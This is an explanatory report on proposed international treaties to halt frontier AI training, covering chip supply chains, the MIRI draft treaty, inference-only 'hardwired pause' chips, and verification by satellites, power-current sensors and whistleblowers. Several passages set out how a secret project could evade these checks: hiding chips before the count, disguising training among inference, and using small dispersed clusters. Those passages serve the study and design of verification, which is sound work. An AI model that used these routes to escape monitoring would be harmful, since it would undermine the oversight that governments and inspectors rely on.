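The most capable models in the United States and China come from companies. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judged in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today", but that this might change as governments recognized how AI could increase their power. A year later, outsiders have no good way to confirm that judgment. Governments have also backed projects openly. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which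 opened in 2018 with government support, announced one of the largest models of its day in 2021, but companies such as DeepSeek have since overtaken it.

Cases of governments directing private laboratories are easier to document, at least in the United States. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5 model, which had fewer safeguards than usual, to a few organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The government helped run the access program. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Later that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone.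 Anthropic restored full access on 1 July. OpenAI also staggered a release that summer at the administration's request.

The American government therefore has enough power over these companies to interrupt a product within weeks of its release, even without a treaty. But all of these actions concerned access to finished models, and a treaty would have to stop the training of new ones. The Chinese government probably has at least as much power over its companies, since a 2017 law requires them to assist state intelligence work, but how far the government directs their research is hard to see from abroad.

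Military programs mostly adapt AI that already exists. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their models for national security work. Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses AI to pick out objects in drone video. Adapting a model for such a task takes far less computing than creating a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A treaty that limits only the largest projects would therefore not restrict most military AI, but it would stop a military program that tried to build a new frontier model.

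### Why the proposals aim at chips

Developers produce a model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's numbers to fit a huge amount of data. The size of a run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP. Using a finished model to answer questions is called inference. The statistician William Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. The chips were in the Stargate data center in Texas, which is larger than Central Park.

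Very few companies can make those chips. Printing their circuits onto silicon takes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it gets their mirrors only from the German company Zeiss. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses the machines to make almost all of the world's most advanced processors. It also dominates advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory AI chips use: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

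A treaty could limit AI chips most precisely at the packaging and memory stages. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. A halt at the packaging stage would therefore disrupt AI chip production without affecting most processors for phones and laptops. If a treaty controlled only the processors, factories could divert some of the other 88 percent of processor production to AI.

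*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. In the worst case, governments could halt production altogether. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a new manufacturing method could one day make the giant factories unnecessary, and judges that existing chips are considerably harder to track than new production. The naval powers of 1922 had an easier task because a battleship was as conspicuous after it left the shipyard as it had been inside, whereas a finished chip is small enough to carry by hand.

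### A draft treaty with a limit on training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed proposal. MIRI thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could kill everyone. The treaty would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the safety problems.

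The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council could admit other powerful states, but the drafters want to keep it small so it can change the rules quickly. Any country could join the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by those two countries alone would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

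In Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent anyone else within its jurisdiction from doing so. This covers both government projects and companies. The draft also bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need neither.

Three training runs illustrate how these limits would work. The largest is the run that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other two are hypothetical. The times are based on each chip doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Nvidia's H100, which the draft uses as its unit, does about that many at half its rated speed in low-precision arithmetic.

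| Training run | Rule under the draft | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free | 4 days | 1.4 hours |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 145 days | 2 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | Forbidden | 8 years | 46 days |

The draft forbids anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so someone could evade the approval rule fairly easily, but they would need two years to reach the upper threshold. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban on large runs much more than the approval rule for medium ones. Someone trying to cheat could also try to link many small groups of chips over a network.

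These are severe limits by the standards of 2026. If Astra's chips did only as much useful work as the ones in the table, its four months of training used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the upper threshold. Companies could keep running such a model but could not train another on that scale.

To apply the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. The draft combines sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring and challenge inspections. Governments would gather the chips into monitored facilities, and inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to them. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. They also reject tracking only new chips, because the number of unmonitored chips matters even if they are a small share of the total.

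The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Safe work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so inspectors could interview them and rely partly on whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that the permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. A new method in such a run would be a sign of illegal research elsewhere.

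Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If any country appeared to be working toward superintelligence, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. The draft includes a procedure for settling disputes, meant to minimize these "Protective Actions". The drafters admit that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that there is no political will for it yet.

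### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Their plan would change which chips exist instead of limiting how much computing each owner may do. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explained the plan in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English.

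Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can run approved models quickly but are useless in practice for training. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Training would stop for "a decade or more", but people could go on using existing AI, and the chip companies would still have something to sell.

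Training requires operations that inference does not. A model answering a question only reads its stored numbers, whereas a training run repeatedly calculates how each number contributed to an error and then changes it. An inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for training. The strictest version has one approved model's numbers built into its circuits, so the owner can't alter them. Eichengreen and colleagues say that such chips already exist but sell poorly because companies replace their leading models so often. If nobody could train a replacement, a chip tied to one model would be a better investment.

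Many of the inference chips on sale today would not reliably prevent training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that owners could probably convert some of them to training without much effort, as somebody has shown with Amazon's Inferentia chip. It rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimates that they would take one to four years to develop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related design, in which circuits in the chip stop it from working without a current license. The chip produces a random number, the licensing authority signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. The owner can't reuse an old license because the number changes each time. But an owner with a valid license could still use the chip for training, because the license controls only whether it runs.

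Until the new chips replace the old ones, governments would have to find and register nearly all of the existing stock and check that nobody was training AI on it. Fithian thinks the register is realistic because chips are expensive enough to leave records. A business that buys $10 million of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. That argument works well for companies, but a government agency pays no tax and can classify its purchases.

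The claim of ten years assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has. It also assumes a nearly complete count of existing chips, close inspection of chip factories, leaders who value long-term cooperation more than a quick advantage, and training methods that don't improve too fast. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the plan may miss one person training a small model on one computer, because going far beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

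A different proposal shows why it matters whether chip production stops. Under Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that if both countries keep adding chips during such a pause, then the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed training could catch up with the frozen frontier. The hardwired pause would mostly avoid this problem, because the new chips could not train anything.

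However, factories would keep making advanced chips under the treaty, so a government that left it could order the old designs again. The Tomahawk missile returned to ground launchers within weeks of the INF Treaty's end because its factories had stayed open to make missiles for ships. Getting new chips would take longer, since a factory needs months to produce them and a large training run needs many thousands, but the skills and machines would still exist.

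### Better algorithms and existing models

One objection to both plans is that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls each year to a third of the previous year's level. Ten years at that rate would cut it by a factor of about 59,000, so a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take two.

In a less extreme case, inspectors could reliably find any hidden group of 1,000 chips, but not a smaller one. A secret project could then match Astra once training became 100 times more efficient, which would take just over four years at the historical rate. The pause would last the promised ten years only if efficiency grew no faster than about 1.6 times a year. Going beyond Astra would take longer at either rate.

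Scher and colleagues answer this objection with their proposed ban on research, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because better algorithms could otherwise make up for a limit on chips, until even home computers became dangerous. They also worry that a single invention could cause a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress.

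Eichengreen and colleagues accept that cheating would become easier to hide as algorithms improve, and make the length of their pause depend on how fast that happens. Their plan may slow the improvement somewhat, because researchers usually test new methods on large numbers of chips, and the historical rate of improvement comes from a period when they had more chips every year. Nobody knows how far that rate would fall if the supply of chips stopped growing. A ten-year pause therefore seems optimistic unless it also restricts research or includes a way to detect quite small groups of chips.

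Besides improving efficiency, a project could get around a limit on training by letting its model compute for longer before it answers, which can improve the results. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the main source of new abilities at the frontier today. The method uses inference, which neither plan forbids, and an inference-only chip might even make it cheaper.

A treaty that stops training also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that once such models exist, governments would have to control inference, and limits on training would matter less. Scher and colleagues agree, but argue that governments should stop before anyone trains such a model, because controls on inference would be much more intrusive. That argument was stronger in November 2025. By the following June, Anthropic was limiting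 a version of Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to selected users, which suggests that some models were already too dangerous for unrestricted use, though that is a long way from superintelligence.

The hardwired pause would control inference better, because its chips would be built to run only models that had passed safety standards. Old chips could still run any model until governments retired them. An approved model might also help researchers invent more efficient training methods, even if nobody could use it to train a successor on the same chips.

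### Which older treaties the provisions resemble

| Provision | Closest historical mechanism | Would it bind a classified government project? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | A banned activity, as in the Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, in law |
| Limits on FLOP and unmonitored chips | A numerical cap, as on interceptors in the ABM Treaty | Yes, if inspectors can reach its chips |
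| Research restrictions | A banned activity, as with the ABM Treaty's limits on development and testing | Yes, but secrecy makes them hard to check |
| End of production of training chips | A banned means, as with the explosions that Orion needed | Yes, once it runs out of older chips |
| Retirement of old chips | Ordered destruction, as in the INF Treaty | Only for the chips that others know about |
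| Rule that companies use all computing for inference | Domestic regulation | No |

A ban on making AI training chips would be the closest parallel to the test ban that ended Orion. The test ban did not mention spacecraft, and a chip ban would not need to mention any particular AI project. But Orion's engineers had no substitute for nuclear explosions to get thrust in space, while AI developers could partly make up for a lack of new chips with old chips and better algorithms. A chip ban would therefore probably slow a determined government for years before stopping it.

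Numerical caps work less well for AI than they did for ships and missiles. Research has made the same amount of training compute about three times as effective each year, while the interceptors limited by the ABM Treaty never improved that fast without changes to their hardware. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore allow a more capable model each year unless research stopped or the council kept lowering the cap, as the draft allows. At the historical rate, a training run just under the cap could match Astra after about six years.

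Another way to set a cap is to base it on the time other countries would need to respond to a breakout. *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, a forum post, takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb. An AI treaty could similarly limit the chips in each country so that building a forbidden model would take at least a year.

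Destroying the chips would make a breakout take longest. The blog post *systematically dismantle the ai compute* argues that any chips left in place will make it harder and harder to rule out a secret project. Scher and colleagues estimated that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild after the chips were destroyed, but they chose to keep the chips under inspection so that people could go on using existing AI. The hardwired pause falls between these two options because it destroys the ability to train AI but keeps an industry that could restore that ability.

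### What would reach a classified project

A treaty can legally bind a government's secret laboratory as easily as it binds a company, but different people would have to stop the work. A government can enforce the treaty against a company by sending inspectors, revoking its license or prosecuting it. If the government itself breaks the treaty, its officials would have to act against themselves, so in practice only other governments, or people inside the project who objected, could stop it.

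Rules that apply only to companies might push work into the government. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, as a stopgap, companies could be required to use all their computing power for inference. Under such a law, a defense agency with its own chips could hire the companies' idle researchers and continue training AI models. China would have no reason to treat the American rule as a pause unless the rule also covered the agency.

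Data center inspections would cover a classified project only if its chips were in a facility that inspectors may enter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on how chips are used cannot rule out training in a secret data center. Even a declared military data center would be a problem, because inspectors might learn about intelligence work unrelated to training. Interviews with researchers would also be less reliable, because a government can classify a project and prosecute employees who talk about it.

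Controls on chip production don't have this weakness. They apply at the factory, so nobody has to find the secret laboratory or get permission to enter it. A classified project would have to use chips its government already had, take them from companies or build a supply chain of its own. Fithian says China has come closest to making everything domestically but still needs foreign components. A country would find it very hard to build such an industry in secret, though it could do so openly if it refused to join the treaty.

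A government could take chips from companies, but this would be disruptive. To get another Astra, it would have to take more than 100,000 chips from paying customers for months, and the company would have to explain the lost income. This would be harder to conceal in China than in the United States, which has a much larger stock of chips. According to Fithian, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone.

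A government that wanted to continue in secret would most likely hold back some chips before the count began. Neither the end of production nor the new inference-only designs would affect those chips, which could keep training models until they wore out. *The Law of Stop* and the other accounts of 2026 describe governments acting on companies whose models everyone knew about, so we can infer little from them about how a government would treat its own undeclared project.

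## Whether secret AI development would be detected in time

A government could break an AI treaty by hiding some of its chips, but it would gain little if other countries found out early enough to respond. To find out, they would have to know where the chips are, what the chips are computing, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Large data centers are fairly easy to find, but automatic checks on what a chip is computing have so far worked only in small tests.

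*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to check that a developer made its models the way it claims and that the models meet the agreed rules. To rule out undeclared computing, they have to account for everything known data centers do and establish that no others exist.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to collect this evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but the technical ones need substantial research before inspectors could trust them against a determined government.

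Several imperfect detection methods can work well in combination. If three methods each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation within a year, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. The real figure could be much lower, because some methods share a weakness. Whistleblower programs and interviews, for example, both depend on how loyal the same employees are to the project.

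| What inspectors need to know | What they can observe | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Usable now for large sites, much weaker for small ones |
| What the chips are computing | Usage records, data traffic, power use, the site itself | Site visits usable now, continuous monitoring still experimental |
| Whether forbidden research goes on | Staff, research records, computer code | Informants and interviews usable now, automated review partly developed |

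### Where the chips are

Sales and company records are a good place to start looking for secret AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, but about a million might still be unaccounted for.

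A million chips is ten times the number that trained Astra, so the records alone cannot rule out a large secret project. But such a project could have at most that many chips, and many of the missing ones probably belong to ordinary businesses. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

Satellites can find many of the other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and must shed the same amount of heat, usually through cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. In one test, a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

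*How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s, below which detection becomes much harder. This estimate rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Companies already use this kind of monitoring. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells them a model of data center activity that draws on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

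Electricity records can help confirm that a building seen in satellite images is a data center. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center uses about the same amount all day. But so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. The records would therefore only give inspectors a list of places to check, and getting them would require the local utility's cooperation, which satellite images don't.

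If a treaty also tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would mainly need to search for hidden chips when the treaty began, so the first count would be unusually important.

### What the chips are computing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to data centers as "currently deployable", but notes that they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of audit, which combines short-notice visits, tests of sample hardware and constant checks for deception, is not yet feasible.

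Continuous monitoring could measure the electric current a chip draws, which varies differently during training and inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He gave a program recordings of only permitted work (inference and idling) and had it flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second training samples, including those from training he had tried to disguise.

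He then ran the program as a continuous monitor. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier in 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp had identified training with 97 percent accuracy from the current, and Rahman and Tajdari had reached 98 percent on nine types of chip using the chips' own readings. Both pairs trained their programs on examples of forbidden work and got worse results when that work was disguised in certain ways.

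Kimpson used a single chip and a tiny model, so it is hard to know how well his method would work in a real data center. At his false alarm rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these by responding only when many monitors raised alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, but he did not test that. The method also requires complete and honest recordings of the permitted work.

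Other proposals call for more detailed records of how a data center uses its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect raw evidence from the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Inspectors would still have to check whether that evidence matched the owner's declaration and whether the declared work was legal. The method applies only to chips that inspectors know about.

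*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could confirm how much computing and data a training run used. Inspectors could then compare every publicly available model with the reported runs, and a model that matched none of them would be evidence of an unreported run. This comparison would miss unreleased models, and the chips would provide no information about data centers that use other kinds.

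The locations a treaty allows for AI data centers would affect how well inspectors could monitor them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping AI chips in buildings that do no other computing, so that inspectors could infer AI activity from a building's total power use. It also suggests keeping the chips away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see military secrets.

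If governments did not trust any of the monitoring, they could turn the chips off. *The Closing Window* describes this as a last resort, in which inspectors from a rival country would check that the chips had no power. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming what it is calculating. But the owner would lose all the income from existing AI, which both of the main treaty proposals try to preserve.

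### Whether forbidden research goes on

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also bans some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban. Eight are meant to find or deter secret projects, twelve are for organizations that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

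Its author, Aaron Scher, considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective ways to find a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding informants: it pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion in total since 2010. The Soviet biological weapons program partly supports Scher's ranking. A defector revealed much of what the West learned about the program, but he did so 17 years after Moscow signed the ban.

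Leaders can make it easier for insiders to report violations by ordering them to do so. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, ordered its employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. Scher recommends that world leaders give similar orders, so that someone working on a secret AI project cannot assume that the government wants it kept quiet.

For declared organizations, he prefers automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect the company's trade secrets. Another would search the questions people ask existing models for forbidden research. He also thinks highly of the draft treaty's check for new methods in permitted training runs. Auditors could work at the companies full time, as American inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

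Scher is more doubtful about several other methods. Written promises from employees would be cheap but ineffective against a competent violator. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable, though he thinks even a weak signal could prompt an investigation. Tests of a model's abilities could also prompt one, since an unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody had found a better method, but nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely enough to treat such an improvement as proof.

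Most of the technical checks on chips are not ready. Researchers still need to develop ways to confirm what data a developer used in training, to recognize a forbidden experiment from a chip's activity, and to make sure a chip runs only approved models. International search warrants have a legal precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever demanded one.

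None of these methods can rule out small secret experiments. About half the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips. A ban would also discourage most people from trying. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative.

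He calls secret data centers the hardest problem and expects it to get worse as AI systems take over more of the research. Today a secret project needs skilled people, any of whom might talk. A project that relied on AI systems would need fewer people, so whistleblower programs and interviews would become less useful just when a hidden data center could achieve more.

### How long a government would have to respond

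Detection helps only if it comes early enough. Daley points out that a system that finds a forbidden training run after someone has finished it and copied the model provides information but no warning. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out how much time there would be.

In Gan's model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both pause their AI development. Before the pause, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

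Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, and that this doubles the speed of research every year. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to close it, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

Each country then compares four outcomes, which Gan scores in arbitrary units. A secret advance that the rival doesn't answer scores 3.2, a pause by both countries 2.5, a race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country resumes work and the cheater gets only 1.0, the score for a race.

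A country does equally well by cheating or complying if its chance of getting caught in time is 32 percent. Cheating has a payoff of 1.0 if the country is caught in time and 3.2 if it isn't, which at that chance averages 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. If the catch-up time halves, inspectors have half as long to reach 32 percent, so the rate at which they would expose a secret advance has to double. In the model, the cost doubles too.

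The agreement can hold only if this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating instead of racing. In the example, each gains 1.5 units before paying for monitoring. Monitoring costs that much 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
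|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement in the example can last longer, through month 25.5, if both countries also do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, because this makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last through month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

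These dates come from one author's illustrative numbers and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its program after a warning, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost.

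The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it, even briefly. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule. If a race carries the 75 percent chance of catastrophe that the AI Futures Project's scenario gives unrestrained development, a leader that catches its rival cheating would at first rather wait than race. The agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

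A 32 percent chance of detection is also low for a treaty about a possible catastrophe. It makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. For a 90 percent chance of catching a follower in time, even at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 units by the same arithmetic. That is more than three times what it gains from cooperating, so a government that insisted on that much certainty would not join the agreement in Gan's example.

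Gan's general result, that growing computing power shortens the time to respond, is more convincing than the dates. The hardwired pause would largely prevent this by stopping that growth, though better algorithms could still shorten the response time.

### Daley's three warnings

Gan treats monitoring as a government expense, like an office or a satellite. He leaves out the possibility that it also exposes governments' secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Daley thinks this problem would be severe for AI, such as under an agreement that required the United States and China to declare every large training run in advance and let each other monitor it.

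Daley first warns that inspectors cannot easily separate evidence of compliance from secrets. The same data center might serve customers, analyze intelligence and train military models. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips the site has, how they connect and how busy they are. They could then work out how quickly the country could expand its computing in a crisis, and where its weak points are.

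He also warns that better monitoring can mean better spying. A satellite or automatic sensor may let a government avoid hosting foreign inspectors, but AI can combine its readings with data on hiring, publications and electricity use to reveal a laboratory's schedule. The government would also have to consider what a rival might learn from stored data years later with better software. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that when new technology improves monitoring, it does not always make an agreement easier to reach.

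Daley expects politicians, not engineers, to decide how much verification is enough, as they did with test-ban inspections. They will have to set the smallest undeclared training run the system must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of a treaty can treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that it is unverifiable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a related difficulty, that it is much harder to prove that something is not happening than to prove that it is.

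These problems can make one another worse. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors may see. The inspectors are then less certain, so opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better sensor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach if the inspected country's worry about what it revealed outweighed the reassurance it gave the rival.

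Daley proposes what he calls filterability. Inspectors would learn whether a country was complying and as little else as possible, and the country could check what they had collected and kept. The automated code review in Scher's catalog is an attempt at this. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in a few limited tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that filterability would work throughout a treaty system against a hostile government.

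### Whether a large training run could stay hidden

Frontier projects may be too large to hide for long. A secret run with as many chips as Astra's would draw about 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. It would also need staff, networking equipment and chips, and other governments would be trying to trace the chip supply. *How to Catch a GPU* says a site of that size would be difficult to hide, but does not rule it out. Daley himself calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished.

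The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, doubts that counting would work, because AI is a general-purpose technology and arms control was never meant for competition over computing, factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason not to treat AI models like missiles, but it is less persuasive for chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

The argument from size and Daley's argument mostly concern different kinds of violation. Satellites can photograph a secret 100-megawatt site from outside, as they photographed the radar at Krasnoyarsk, so finding one doesn't require access to anyone's secrets. A forbidden training run inside a declared data center is more like the Soviet biological program, which shared its institutes with legitimate medical work. The building would look the same in satellite photographs whether its chips were serving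 customers or training a new model, so inspectors would need the kind of access that Daley expects governments to resist.

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a secret project could become small enough to escape detection. At the historical rate, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years, and a site with 10,000 chips is the smallest that satellites reliably find. On present evidence, other countries would probably notice a secret frontier-scale site in the first year or two of a treaty, but there is little assurance that they would after that.

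The joint tests that Daley recommends would provide the deciding evidence for declared data centers. They would measure what a monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. American and Chinese engineers could try one in an ordinary commercial data center. The hosts would start some training runs without announcing them, and their security services would study what else the sensors had revealed. If the inspectors found nearly all the runs and the security services found few leaks, Daley's cycle would be much weaker than he fears. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for detecting nuclear tests, about ten times as long as the AI pause in Gan's example.

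## Whether governments would sign and carry out an AI treaty

Better monitoring helps only governments that want an agreement. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but nothing they had announced would limit the training of new models. The United States' lead in AI also gives it a particular reason to avoid such a limit.

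### What each country would gain and lose

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the success of arms control depends on whether it is desirable and feasible. States want to limit a weapon when it seems more horrible than useful. They count cruelty to soldiers and harm to civilians as horrors, along with the risk that a weapon will upset the political order or start an arms race. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can follow it, whether they can check on each other, and how many must take part.

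For frontier AI, desirability is probably the bigger obstacle. A treaty would protect the United States and China from losing control of a superintelligence, but a government would count that as a gain only if it believed in the danger. The United States would keep its lead while the treaty lasted but give up the chance to widen it. China would no longer have to race with fewer chips, but it would have to accept second place and admit inspectors. Both militaries would give up better models, whose military value nobody can yet estimate. Lamberth and Scharre note that states tend to keep their options open when they are unsure what a new technology will do for them.

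The feasibility of an AI treaty depends on what it tries to control. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to a 19th-century ban on industrialization, and they expect that any rule on military AI would need many countries to take part because the technology is so widespread. A limit on the largest training runs would need far fewer countries, since few have enough chips. It would also be clearer than a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors can compare the number of operations in a training run with a limit but might argue for years about whether a model counted as superintelligent.

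Even a clear rule can fail to achieve its purpose. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which was technically legal. A limit on training AI models would leave a similar gap, because developers could instead improve models by having them compute for longer before they answer.

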